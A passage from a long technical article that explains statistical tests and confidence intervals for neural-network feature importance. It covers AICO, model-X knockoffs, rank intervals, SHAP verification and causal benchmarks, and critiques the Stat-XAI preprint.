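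AICO's low count is partly due to its null hypothesis. Training usually gives a useless feature a small weight by chance, which makes predictions on new cases worse slightly more often than better. Hiding the feature therefore tends to help, which puts its median effect below zero, and with 500,000 test cases the test almost never rejects. In 2,000 repetitions at the 5% level, five of the seven irrelevant features had at most two rejections each. The other two, which had a correlation of 0.85, had 117 and 118. Replacing one of the pair with its average while leaving the other unchanged produces combinations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions can be poor. The counts fell sharply when the researchers averaged several networks and replaced each feature with a value predicted from the other features.

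Giesecke and colleagues point out that such rejections can be correct. If the fitted network does worse without a feature in most cases, AICO's null is false for that network, even if the feature played no role in generating the data.

The version of AICO described so far leaves the other features at their true values. A stand-alone version hides every feature and then restores one. In the simulations, this version never reported either of two features that acted only through their product, because restoring one does not help while the other is hidden. It would miss the drift in the test-reading example for a similar reason.

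### Model-X knockoffs

Neither test described so far controls the share of false discoveries in the whole list, although an analyst can apply a standard correction to AICO's p-values. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues designed model-X knockoffs to control that share in *Panning for Gold* (2016). For each feature, the method tests the null hypothesis that the feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known.

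The method gives every feature $X_j$ a dummy copy $\tilde X_j$, called a knockoff, which serves as a negative control. An irrelevant feature should look no more important than its knockoff. For this comparison to be fair, the knockoffs must satisfy an exchangeability condition for every subset $A$ of the features:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(A)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X), \qquad \tilde X \perp Y \mid X$$

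The first part means that swapping the features in $A$ with their knockoffs does not change the joint distribution of all the columns. The second means that the knockoffs contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the real features, which holds if the analyst builds them without using the outcome.

Shuffling a feature's values would not produce a valid knockoff. In the test-reading example, exposure is conditionally null but has a correlation of 0.71 with severity. A shuffled copy would have no correlation with severity, so exposure would easily score higher than the copy. A proper knockoff has the same covariances with the test reading and the drift as exposure does. Since severity is $S - D$, the knockoff also has a correlation of 0.71 with severity, and exposure has no advantage over it.

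Next, the analyst computes an importance score $Z_j$ for each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff, typically from one model that has both as inputs. The knockoff statistic is the difference

$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$$

Other formulas are allowed if swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of $W_j$. The scores can come from almost any method, and *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) explicitly includes Bayesian ones. For a null feature, exchangeability makes $W_j$ equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate, usually somewhat too high, of how many null features have $W_j \ge t$. For a target rate $q$, the threshold is

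$$T = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\})} \le q\right\}$$

and the method reports every feature with $W_j \ge T$.

Suppose that at some threshold $t$, 10 features have statistics of at least $t$ and 1 has a statistic of $-t$ or less. The estimated share of false discoveries is

$$\frac{1 + 1}{10} = 0.2$$

so the analyst can report the 10 features at a target of 20%. If a lower threshold added one more negative statistic and no positive ones, the estimate would rise to 3/10 and that threshold would fail. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact, but it also sets a minimum length for the list. Even with no negative statistics, a target of 20% requires at least 5 reported features, and a target of 5% requires at least 20.

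The guarantee covers the average over repeated datasets, so any single list may contain a larger share of false discoveries. It holds at any sample size, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes, and for any relationship between the features and the outcome. But the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features. According to *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), control of the false discovery rate "relies entirely" on that knowledge and on producing copies that satisfy the exchangeability condition. Analysts can realistically know the distribution when they have generated the data, but they have to estimate it for real measurements.

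Giesecke and colleagues included two knockoff methods in their comparison. One treated the features as jointly normal, although some were binary, counts or heavy-tailed, and the other used a neural network to learn their distribution. Across ten repetitions, the normal version found all 12 relevant features every time, but 21 of its selections (about 15%) were false. The neural version made 8 false selections (about 7%) and sometimes missed features that acted through interactions.

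These figures are weak evidence about the guarantee above. With 19 features, the threshold rule cannot report anything at a target of 5%, because it would need at least 20. The comparison must have used a weaker rule, most likely one without the extra 1 in the numerator. That would also explain why the results for 5% and 1% are identical, since with so few features both targets would require only that no statistic be as negative as the threshold.

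### Knockoffs with ARD weights

As described earlier, ARD keeps an irrelevant feature in about 32% of datasets, regardless of their size. With 10 relevant and 90 irrelevant features, all uncorrelated, it would keep about 29 of the irrelevant ones, and nearly three quarters of the features it kept would be false discoveries. Knockoffs can fix this because their guarantee does not depend on which method produces the scores.

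Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2020), in *An Automatic Relevance Determination Prior Bayesian Neural Network for Controlled Variable Selection*, tried this combination. They trained a Bayesian neural network with an ARD prior and scored each input by the sum of its squared weights into the first hidden layer:

$$Z_j = \sum_k w_{kj}^2$$

(Their printed threshold formula counts $W_j \ge -t$ in the denominator, apparently a misprint for $W_j \ge t$.)

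The simulated data had 100 normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and weaker correlations between features further apart. The outcome was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 randomly chosen features, plus noise. Mbuvha and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times and compared the ARD scores with the same sum of squares from an ordinary neural network and with a random forest's permutation importance.

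All three kinds of score kept the false discovery rate below the target, as expected, because the researchers had drawn the features from a known normal distribution and could construct suitable knockoffs. The comparison is more informative about power, the share of relevant features that a method finds. ARD had the highest power at every target, followed by the ordinary network and the random forest, but its advantage over the ordinary network was significant only at the 10% level.

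They also used 7,384 records from a Norwegian wind farm to predict power output from 11 features. For each method, they trained an ordinary network on the selected features and measured its prediction error.

| Target false discovery rate | Error with ARD's features | Error with the ordinary network's features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7,326 | 7,258 |
| 0.25 | 6,124 | 6,745 |
| 0.3 | 5,173 | 7,428 |
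| 0.4 | 3,718 | 4,398 |
| 0.5 | 2,992 | 3,230 |

ARD's features gave better predictions at every target except the strictest. In both columns, the error at a target of 0.5 was less than half the error at 0.2, which suggests that the strict targets excluded useful features. Such exclusions are hard to avoid with only 11 features, because a target of 0.2 requires at least 5 reported features and hardly any negative statistics. The random forest's scores produced no selections at targets below 0.5. It is unclear whether the guarantee holds for these data, because the distribution of the features is unknown and the records form a time series, which violates the method's assumption that they are independent.

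### Correct discoveries that are not causes

The three tests have different nulls, assumptions and guarantees.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| nFBST | The feature's effect is zero, for example a zero slope at one case | The network fits well and its approximate posterior is accurate | Asymptotic only |
| AICO | Hiding the feature raises a fixed model's loss in at most half of cases | Independent test cases, kept out of training | Exact limit on the error rate for each feature |
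| Knockoffs | The feature adds no information given the others | The distribution of the features is known | Limit on the average share of false discoveries |

If the recorded severities in the earlier regression on 100 typical cases have noise of variance 1, the posterior means for the test reading and the drift are 10 and about 7 standard deviations from zero, so both nFBST evidence values are negligible. For AICO, with the model $S - D$ and squared error, hiding the reading adds $S^2$ to the loss and hiding the drift adds $D^2$, which gives median effects of 1.36 and 0.45. Exposure has a median effect of zero because the model ignores it.

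Knockoffs would also favour the reading and the drift, the two conditionally relevant features. If the analyst regresses severity on all the features and their knockoffs and uses the absolute weights as scores, these two have $W_j = 1$ and the others have $W_j = 0$. The estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so with only four features, the method cannot report this pair at a target below 0.5. Scores based on correlation would instead give the drift a negative statistic, because the drift is uncorrelated with severity but its knockoff is not.

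If the clinic logs the drift twice and the model gives each log half the weight, AICO reports both logs, because hiding either one makes the predictions worse. Knockoffs report neither, because exchangeability forces the knockoff of each log to be identical to the log itself, so its statistic is zero. Each answer is correct for the null hypothesis that its method tests. Raskutti and colleagues therefore warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same null.

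Now suppose the clinic has ten instruments, each with its own drift log, and each adds a little unrecorded noise. No combination of readings now gives the exact severity, so exposure becomes conditionally relevant, along with all ten readings and all ten drifts. In a large enough sample, knockoffs with suitable scores could select these 21 features at a target false discovery rate of 5%, and every one would be a true discovery under the conditional null. But exposure would still be the only feature on the list that causes the disease, so under the causal null the other 20, or about 95% of the list, would be false discoveries.

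## Uncertainty about a feature's rank

Knockoffs limit the average share of false discoveries on a list, but they do not measure how certain the order of the list is. People often use only the order, as when a laboratory studies the three top-ranked genes and ignores the scores. Standard errors for the scores are not enough to show how certain a feature's rank is, because the rank also depends on the scores of all the other features.

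### Error bars on scores and on ranks

An analyst scores each of the five features in a hypothetical loan-default model by its average absolute SHAP value over 100 applicants. Debt scores 7 and age scores 6, each with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% error bars run from about 6 to 8 for debt and from about 5 to 7 for age. They overlap, so the order looks uncertain.

But both averages come from the same applicants, so their errors may rise and fall together. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

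$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

The standard error of the difference between debt and age depends on how correlated their errors are, which their separate error bars don't show. If the correlation is 0.82, the standard error of the difference is 0.3, so the gap of 1 is 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence that debt ranks higher. If the errors are independent, it is 0.71, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

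Close scores can make a feature's rank uncertain even when most of the order is stable. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from seven features, then ranked the features on each of 1,000 random samples of 50 cases. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, with the month and working-day features swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

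Picking features by rank also makes the error bars on their scores unreliable, because chance errors often help lift a feature to the top. If 100 features had the same true score and independent normal errors, the 95% interval of the highest scorer would contain its true score only 8% of the time. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) reports simulations of this effect with 100 ranked parameters, in which ordinary intervals contained the true value much less often than their nominal level.

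### Where the uncertainty comes from

A ranking can change for at least five reasons, and no method here covers them all.

- **Sampling inside the explanation method.** SHAP programs usually try a random selection of feature subsets, and LIME generates random points around a case. Running either one again can change the ranking, even with the same model and the same case. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, mainly address this source.
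- **The finite set of explained cases.** A global score is an average over some sample of cases. Neuhof and Benjamini mainly address this source, and Goldwasser and Hooker's tests also apply to it.
- **The finite training data.** A different training sample would have produced a different model. Neuhof and Benjamini cover this in a version that retrains the model many times.
- **The posterior over models.** Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, turn this posterior into intervals for importance scores. RATE also uses it, but returns a single score per feature, with no interval.
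- **The choice among equally accurate models.** Two models can predict equally well and rely on different features. One of Marx and colleagues' methods covers this by searching for the most extreme scores among nearly optimal models.

Which sources of uncertainty matter depends on the user. An auditor examining one deployed model can ignore the other models its developer might have trained, but a scientist studying the process behind the data has to account for them.

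In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the standard deviation of permutation importance scores fell as the number of explained cases increased, but hardly changed with more shuffles.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A rank interval is a range of ranks that contains a feature's true rank with a stated probability. Neuhof and Benjamini define the true rank as the rank that the same model and scoring method would give with unlimited cases. Tied features share a range of true ranks.

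The method compares every pair of features. It subtracts one feature's score from the other's in each case, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above or below zero. Because the test uses differences within cases, it accounts for the correlation between the two features' scores.

Many tests give many chances for error, so the method then adjusts the p-values. Holm's procedure sorts them, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first adjusted value above the limit. This keeps the probability of even one wrong verdict below the limit. (An alternative, Min-P, uses resampling to account for dependence between the tests and is slightly more precise when scores are correlated.)

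Finally, the method counts each feature's significant wins and losses. With $p$ features and rank 1 at the top,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{losses}, \qquad \text{worst rank} = p - \text{wins}$$

(Neuhof and Benjamini number the ranks from the bottom, which reverses the two formulas.)

Suppose that in the loan model every difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.3. Five features form ten pairs, and testing both directions makes 20 tests. Repayment history scores far above the other features and postcode far below them, which settles seven pairs and leaves 13 tests. Debt scores 3.3 standard errors above age, with a p-value of about 0.0006. Holm's procedure multiplies this by 13, giving 0.008, which is below the limit of 0.1. Debt scores 2 standard errors above income, with a p-value of 0.024, but the adjusted value is 12 × 0.024 = 0.29, so this pair stays undecided. Income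 and age also stay undecided because their scores are even closer.

| Feature | Score | Wins | Losses | 90% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 10.0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt | 7.0 | 2 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Income | 6.4 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Age | 6.0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 |
| Postcode | 2.0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The 90% confidence level applies to all the intervals in the table together. An interval can miss a true rank only if at least one significant result is wrong, and Holm's procedure limits the probability of that to 10%. Neuhof and Benjamini take this theorem from work by Diaa Al Mohamad, Jelle Goeman and Erik van Zwet. An analyst can also use the intervals to select features. Only repayment history, debt and income have intervals that reach the top two ranks, so these three features include the true top two with at least 90% probability.

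The bicycle data with 50 cases gave a similar result. Hour, year, weather and day had exact ranks, while the intervals for temperature, working day and month overlapped. Ties produce the widest intervals. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of zero, and each got an interval covering the bottom 31 ranks.

### Why bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap is a simpler approach. The analyst draws new samples from the existing cases, ranks the features in each one, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of each feature's ranks. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks. In its simulations, joint bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage unless the true scores were very far apart.

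Bootstrap ranks can mislead when features are nearly tied, because they centre on the observed order, which is then mostly chance. Suppose 100 features have almost the same true score, with independent errors of equal size. The feature whose true rank is 5 could have almost any observed rank. By a rough calculation, its nominal 90% interval would include rank 5 in only about a quarter of datasets.

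Neuhof and Benjamini compared the bootstrap with their own method and an older one based on pairwise comparisons, using 486 combinations of settings with 10 to 50 features. The target was for a method's intervals to cover all the true ranks at once 90% of the time. The bootstrap fell below this target in some conditions. The other two methods covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so their intervals were wider than necessary.

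Pairwise tests can fail too. In one simulation with 30 features, some SHAP scores had extremely long tails, with a few cases far larger than the rest. The table shows how often all the intervals contained the true ranks.

| Cases explained | Holm | Min-P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

Coverage got worse with more cases. Most samples probably contained too few of the rare large values, so the averages were misleading, while the larger samples made more of the differences look significant. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. But many robust tests compare medians or trimmed averages, and intervals based on those tests would describe a different ranking.

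To study the effect of the training data, they trained random forests on samples of 3,000 COMPAS records and treated each model's permutation scores as one observation. With 10 models, the ranks of the seven features were still uncertain. The rank intervals describe the average ranking over retrained models, so they can become narrow even if individual models continue to disagree. The training samples also came from the same 6,172 records and must have overlapped, so training more models cannot replace collecting more data.

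### Verifying the top of a SHAP or LIME ranking

Someone who needs only the top few features can use a more powerful test. Goldwasser and Hooker first test whether the leading feature is really the best, allowing for the fact that the analyst picked it because it came first. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the leader passes if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

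where $\hat\phi$ is an estimated score, $\sigma$ is its standard error and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of error. For an error probability of 10%, the threshold is 1.645. The procedure then tests the second feature against everything below it, and continues until a test fails. If it stops after $K$ successes, the order of the top $K$ features is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

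Suppose the five loan scores were SHAP values for a single applicant, with independent sampling errors and a standard error of 0.3 for each difference. Repayment history passes easily, and debt passes because its lead over income is 2 standard errors. Income leads age by only 1.33 standard errors, so the procedure stops with two verified ranks. The new test can separate debt from income where the pairwise intervals could not, because it needs no correction for the number of comparisons. Debt passes only if it scores significantly higher than every lower-ranked feature, so adding more features makes a false pass less likely.

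A second procedure checks which features belong in the top $K$, but not their order. It would verify the top four loan features but not the top three, because the relevance scores of income and age are too close to tell which ranks higher.

Both procedures assume that the scores are unbiased, normal and independent, with known variances. Some SHAP programs use the same random subsets for every feature, which makes the errors correlated. Goldwasser and Hooker found that their procedures still stayed within the error limit in their experiments.

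If verification fails, the analyst can draw more samples, but repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds raises the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test with a stricter threshold, which allows the analyst to check the results at any time. StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features it could not separate and draws new ones, using this estimate of how many each feature needs:

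$$n' = z_{1-\alpha/2}^2 \cdot \frac{s_i^2 + s_j^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two estimated scores, and $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of a single sample for each feature. If the loan scores used 100 samples per feature, separating income from age would take about 152 new samples per feature. A gap half as large would take four times as many, and no number of samples would separate two features that are exactly tied.

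The argument for StableSHAP's guarantee is that discarding the old samples makes each new test independent of earlier results. But errors accumulate across independent tests too. If two features are exactly tied, two rounds at the 10% level give a 19% chance of declaring a winner. The guarantee is therefore doubtful for close pairs that need several rounds, although the limit on samples restricts the number of rounds.

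Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five datasets. They explained 30 cases per dataset, repeated each explanation 50 times, and treated the most common ranking as the correct one. They counted a run that verified nothing as error-free. The table gives the highest error rate for any case in the settings where the procedure could finish.

| Procedure | Limit of 10% | Limit of 20% |
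|---|---|---|
| Checking existing SHAP scores | 8% | 12% |
| StableSHAP | 10% | 20% |
| SPRT-SHAP | 0% | 8% |
| Adapted LIME procedure | 6% | 8% |

SPRT-SHAP made few errors but often failed to finish. With a limit of 10%, it could not verify the order of the top five features on any dataset. The LIME version needs an extra correction because LIME selects features one at a time and generates new data at each step. It failed to verify the top five on two datasets.

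StableSHAP generally needed fewer samples than SPRT-SHAP because it concentrates them on the pairs of features that are hard to separate. On census data, the top feature, marital status, needed only the initial 100 samples. The total number of samples was similar to the default in standard SHAP software.

Without extra sampling, the procedure verified few ranks. On German credit data, the median number of verified ranks was one at the stricter limits and two at a limit of 20%. At 5%, in more than a quarter of cases, the procedure could not verify even the top feature. More computation can remove this uncertainty. For a linear model such as the clinic's $S - D$, the independence formula gives the scores exactly. These single-case tests do not cover uncertainty about the model itself.

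*Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen et al., 2025) presents RAMPART, a method that combines many models fitted to random subsets of the cases and features, and concentrates computation on the most promising features. The paper proves that RAMPART finds the correct top-$k$ order with high probability under mild conditions. But leaving out features can change what a score means. If one of the clinic's models left out the drift, exposure would get a weight of 1/2, although the full model gives it zero.

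### Bayesian intervals and coverage checks

With a posterior over models, the analyst can draw many models, score the features in each, and take the middle 95% of each feature's scores as an interval. Marx and colleagues adjust the end points for the number of draws. With 100 draws, the interval runs from the second-smallest score to the second-largest, and the score from another draw would fall inside it with 96% probability. The analyst can also rank the features in each draw to get probabilities for each feature's rank.

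A Bayesian importance method can leave out uncertainty about the model. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (Adamczewski, Harder and Park, 2020) keeps one trained model fixed, multiplies its inputs by weights that add up to 1, and fits an approximate posterior for the weights. For the clinic's model $S - D$, with squared error and plenty of data, the best weights are 2/3 for the test reading and 1/3 for the drift. A narrow posterior around these weights would be valid only for that model.

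Checking coverage requires known true scores. Marx and colleagues therefore simulated data from linear models with three normally distributed features, the first two of which had a correlation of 0.99:

$$y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \theta_3x_3 + \varepsilon$$

They drew 100 sets of true weights from a standard normal distribution, generated 100 cases from each, and computed intervals for each feature's average absolute Shapley value. Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true value, and the target was 95%.

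| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive method fitted 100 ridge regression models and reported the spread of their scores. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it tends to share an effect between two similar features. In an example where only the first feature mattered, the models consistently underestimated its importance. They probably all had the same bias, which would not show up in the spread of their scores.

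The conformal method draws a model from the prior, simulates outcomes from it, fits a new model to those outcomes, and records how far the new model's scores are from the true ones. After 100 repetitions, the 96th-smallest distance becomes the margin around the real model's scores. The method does not need a posterior, but its guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one because it holds on average over the prior instead of for the data at hand.

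The Bayesian intervals depend on the prior. When the true weights had a mean of 1 but the prior had a mean of 0, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal intervals still covered 99%. A posterior can therefore produce narrow intervals that miss the true value much more often than stated.

These figures are for scores, and ranks can remain uncertain even when the score intervals are valid. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the 100 cases are perfectly typical. The data determine the sum of the first two weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, but each weight separately with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the correct prior, the probability that the first feature outranks the second is only 69%, even though the second has no effect.

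Rank intervals from a posterior can have the same weakness as bootstrap intervals. With a flat prior and normal errors, posterior draws centre on the observed scores, just as bootstrap samples do, so intervals for many nearly tied features would miss the true ranks as often as bootstrap intervals do. A prior that pulls the scores towards each other can reduce the problem.

### Equally accurate models

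More data often reduces the uncertainty described so far, but it doesn't help us choose between models that make the same predictions. Suppose again that the clinic logs the drift twice, as $D_1$ and $D_2$. The models $S - D_1$ and $S - D_2$ both predict perfectly, but they rank the two logs in opposite orders. The model $S - 3D_1 + 2D_2$ also predicts perfectly. Under the independence approximation, its average absolute SHAP values are 2.39 for the first log, 1.60 for the second and 1.38 for the test reading, which falls to third place.

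A Bayesian analysis would not remove this ambiguity. With independent standard normal priors on the weights, the posterior would give the test reading a 92% probability of ranking first, no matter how many cases the clinic collected. The other 8% comes from models with large opposite weights on the two logs, and the prior alone determines how likely those models are.

Models that are slightly less accurate allow more disagreement. With a single drift log, the linear model

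$$\tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{2}{3}S - \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

has a mean squared error of 1/6 and still accounts for 92% of the variation in severity. Exposure has as much weight as drift in this model, and none in $S - D$. If the clinic accepted any model with an error of up to 0.2, it could find one that ranked exposure second and another that ranked it last.

The frequentist method of Marx and colleagues measures this range directly. It searches for the highest and lowest scores a feature receives from any model whose loss on the data is within a chosen margin of the lowest loss. It does this by training models for both a low loss and an extreme score. In the three-feature test, its intervals were about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones because the margin comes from a worst-case bound. Fisher and colleagues used a similar range for their COMPAS analysis.

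Marx and colleagues also computed conformal intervals for eight real datasets. For cars' fuel consumption, they could say with little uncertainty that engine displacement, horsepower and weight were important. For a protein dataset, they could draw no meaningful conclusion about the features' relative importance, and they suggest this may be because competing models rely on different features.

### Certain ranks and the wrong question

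Even a correct rank interval applies only to the score the analyst chose. For the clinic's original model, $S - D$, and 100 typical cases, the average absolute SHAP values are 1.38 for the test reading and 0.80 for the drift, a gap of 5.6 standard errors. Pairwise tests would give the reading rank 1, the drift rank 2, and exposure and the unrelated variable each an interval of 3 to 4.

Pattern's covariance scores would rank exposure second and tie drift with the unrelated variable. With enough cases, both rankings would be practically certain but would still disagree about exposure and drift. Neuhof and Benjamini leave disagreement between scoring methods to future work, and Marx and colleagues caution that even an explanation of the true data-generating distribution does not generally have causal implications. Neither of the clinic's rankings puts exposure first, although exposure is the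 only one of the four features that causes the disease.

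## Ground truth from a known causal structure

No one can judge which of the clinic's two rankings is closer to the causes of the disease without already knowing those causes. Researchers therefore test ranking methods on data whose causal structure they know because they wrote the equations that generated the data, sampled it from a published causal graph, or intervened in a laboratory.

### Where the known answers come from

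In a simulation, the researcher writes the structural equations and so knows which features are relevant. If a method ranks an irrelevant feature first in data that satisfy all its assumptions, the method is at fault. A correct ranking is less conclusive, because real data may contain hidden common causes, feedback or measurement errors that the equations leave out.

A published network is a causal graph for a real subject, together with tables that give each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, Gupta and De (2026) generated 1,000 artificial cases from each of six published networks, which have 20 to 76 variables and cover subjects that include congenital heart disease, intensive-care monitoring and severe weather. Nobody designed these graphs to suit the method under test, which removes one source of bias. Errors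 in the original medicine or meteorology don't affect the scoring, because the cases come from the graph rather than from real observations. For the same reason, a good score does not show that the method would find the causes of heart disease in a hospital's records.

Laboratory interventions can identify causes in real systems. For instance, a biologist can block a protein with a drug and measure the other proteins in the cell. If the drug acts on nothing else and another protein's level changes, the blocked protein affects it, directly or through intermediates. If nothing changes, the effect may be absent, too small to detect, or hidden because another pathway compensates. Biologists can manipulate only some of the variables, so the list of known causes is usually incomplete. If a method correctly ranks an undiscovered cause highly, the evaluation counts that as an error.

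### Scores and chance performance

Most tests mark every feature as a cause or a non-cause and compare the ranking with the marks.

| Score | Meaning | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Probability that a random cause outranks a random non-cause | 0.5 |
| Precision among the top $k$ | Share of the top $k$ features that are causes | Share of causes among all features |
| Recall among the top $k$ | Share of all causes that are in the top $k$ | $k$ divided by the number of features |
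| False discovery rate | Average share of non-causes among the reported features | Share of non-causes among all features |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between the ranking and the true order, from −1 to 1 | 0 on average |

A ranking can have a high AUC but low precision among its top features. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features are causes, and a method ranks 40 non-causes first and the 10 causes next. Each cause outranks 950 of the 990 non-causes, so the AUC is 0.96. But none of the top 10 features is a cause, so the precision among them is zero, and a laboratory that could test only 10 features would find no causes by following the ranking.

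Rank correlation needs a true order as well as a list of causes. Spearman's version, for $p$ features without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s rank and its true rank. With few features, random rankings often score well. For five features, the standard deviation of $\rho$ under random ranking is 0.5, so a single value of 0.5 means very little.

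In the test-reading example, exposure is the only cause among the four features. Permutation importance ranks it below the reading and the drift and ties it with the unrelated variable, which gives an AUC of (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or 0.17. Plain correlation ranks exposure second and has an AUC of 0.67. If the answer key listed the features that the model $S - D$ relies on instead of the causes, permutation importance would score 1 and correlation 0.63. Readers therefore can't interpret an AUC until the researcher says what the key contains.

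### Stat-XAI and the six loan data sets

The preprint *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Statistical Inference* introduces Stat-XAI, which tests whether each feature is associated with a trained model's predictions and discards features with a p-value of 0.05 or more. It ranks the rest by effect size, such as a feature's correlation with the predictions or the share of their variance that the feature explains. The preprint tests Stat-XAI on six invented data sets, each with 10,000 loan applicants, and claims that the method identifies the causes behind the outcome.

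The first data set has five features, each with three categories, which the generator codes as 0, 1 and 2. Three of them determine an approval score:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{credit history} + 2 \times \text{loan amount} + 1.5 \times \text{income} + \text{noise}$$

The lender approves applicants whose score is above average. Postcode and education play no part.

Credit history and loan amount have the same coefficient, and the preprint labels the causal strength of both as "High". But loan amount has more influence on the score because it varies more across applicants, taking its extreme values in 60% of cases compared with 50% for credit history. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation gives the typical size of its contribution.

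| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 2 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Credit history | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Income | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.12 |

The correct order by influence is therefore loan amount, credit history, then income. If we based the answer key on the coefficients, the first two would tie, and we would treat a method's correct ordering of them as arbitrary.

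The second data set uses the same equation but keeps the score as the outcome. Squaring the products shows that the three features account for 43%, 35% and 22% of the variance that comes from the features. Stat-XAI's effect sizes for a standard neural network were fairly close to these shares, at 38%, 33% and 23%.

Much simpler methods would recover it too. The generator draws all the features independently, so postcode and education can correlate with the score only by chance. With 10,000 cases, a chance correlation is typically about 0.01, while the three causes have correlations of about 0.50, 0.45 and 0.36. The preprint's own bar charts of the correlations between features and outcomes separate the causes from the other features in all six data sets. In the third and fourth sets, noise contributes only about 0.1% of the variance of the score, which makes the task even easier.

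With independent features and additive effects, a feature that is relevant in one sense is relevant in nearly every sense. The data sets contain no suppressors, no near-copies of causes and no effects of the outcome, so a method that would fail on any of these can still get a perfect score. Stat-XAI is one such method. For the clinic's model $S - D$, the predictions equal the severities, so Stat-XAI's scores would be the features' plain correlations with severity. It would rank the test reading first and exposure second, and discard the drift.

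The preprint's comparison with SHAP is also weak. SHAP scores every feature and has no cut-off, and the preprint mostly counts all the features as selected. SHAP's precision is then the share of features that are causes, which is 0.6 when three of five are. SHAP ranked every cause above every non-cause on the first four data sets, for both networks tested.

Some of the reported figures can't be right. On the first data set, SHAP reportedly found all three causes with a precision of 0.5, which would mean it selected six features when there were only five. Stat-XAI's precision on the same data set is given as 0.75 in one place and 0.6 in another. The 0.75 fits the results, since the method kept four features and three of them were causes.

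SHAP's poor result on the sixth data set, which has ten features, five of them causes, seems more likely to come from an error in the computation, such as mislabelled columns, than from a failure of SHAP. For one network, the reported SHAP values rank loan purpose first, region, which is irrelevant, second and income last, which gives an AUC of 0.36. But according to the preprint, income explains 33% of the variance in that network's predictions and loan purpose 4%. Since the features are independent and there are almost no interactions, income's average absolute SHAP value should be more than twice that of loan purpose, but the reported value is one seventeenth of loan purpose's. The comparison table also repeats the sixth data set's SHAP ranks for the fifth, although the text gives different ranks for the fifth, in which the causes rank highest.

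Stat-XAI's significance filter also let through more irrelevant features than expected at its 5% level. Of the 36 tests of non-causal features across the six data sets and two networks, ten were significant, when about two should have been by chance. This is probably because training gave these features small weights, which a large sample can detect. If so, the significant results correctly show that these features affect the networks' predictions, even though they don't cause loan approval.

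The method's scores for pairs of features have a more basic fault, because the test measures only whether the two features together are associated with the prediction. In the first data set, the pair of credit history and postcode scores 0.434, almost all of it due to credit history, which scores 0.433 alone. That effect still counts towards postcode's total. Postcode's scores over all its pairs sum to 1.47, compared with 2.43 for loan amount, even though the loan equation contains no interactions.

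The preprint also applies Stat-XAI to real German credit data. Because the true causes are unknown, it checks whether the rankings stay stable when a little noise is added to the data, and reports that they do. This stability is weak evidence that the rankings are correct. The method selected six features for one network and five for the other, and only credit history appeared in both lists.

### Nonlinear signals among noise features

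Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, built a much harder test. They hid a few relevant features among up to about 2,000 irrelevant ones, with only 1,000 cases, and made sure that no straight line could separate the two classes. They used five artificial data sets:

- **RING** has two relevant features, which give each case a position in a square. Cases inside a ring-shaped band are positive. Neither feature has a linear correlation with the class, but each one alone still carries some information about it.
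- **XOR** also has two relevant features. Cases in two opposite quarters of the square are positive, so each feature is useless without the other, like the two coins described earlier.
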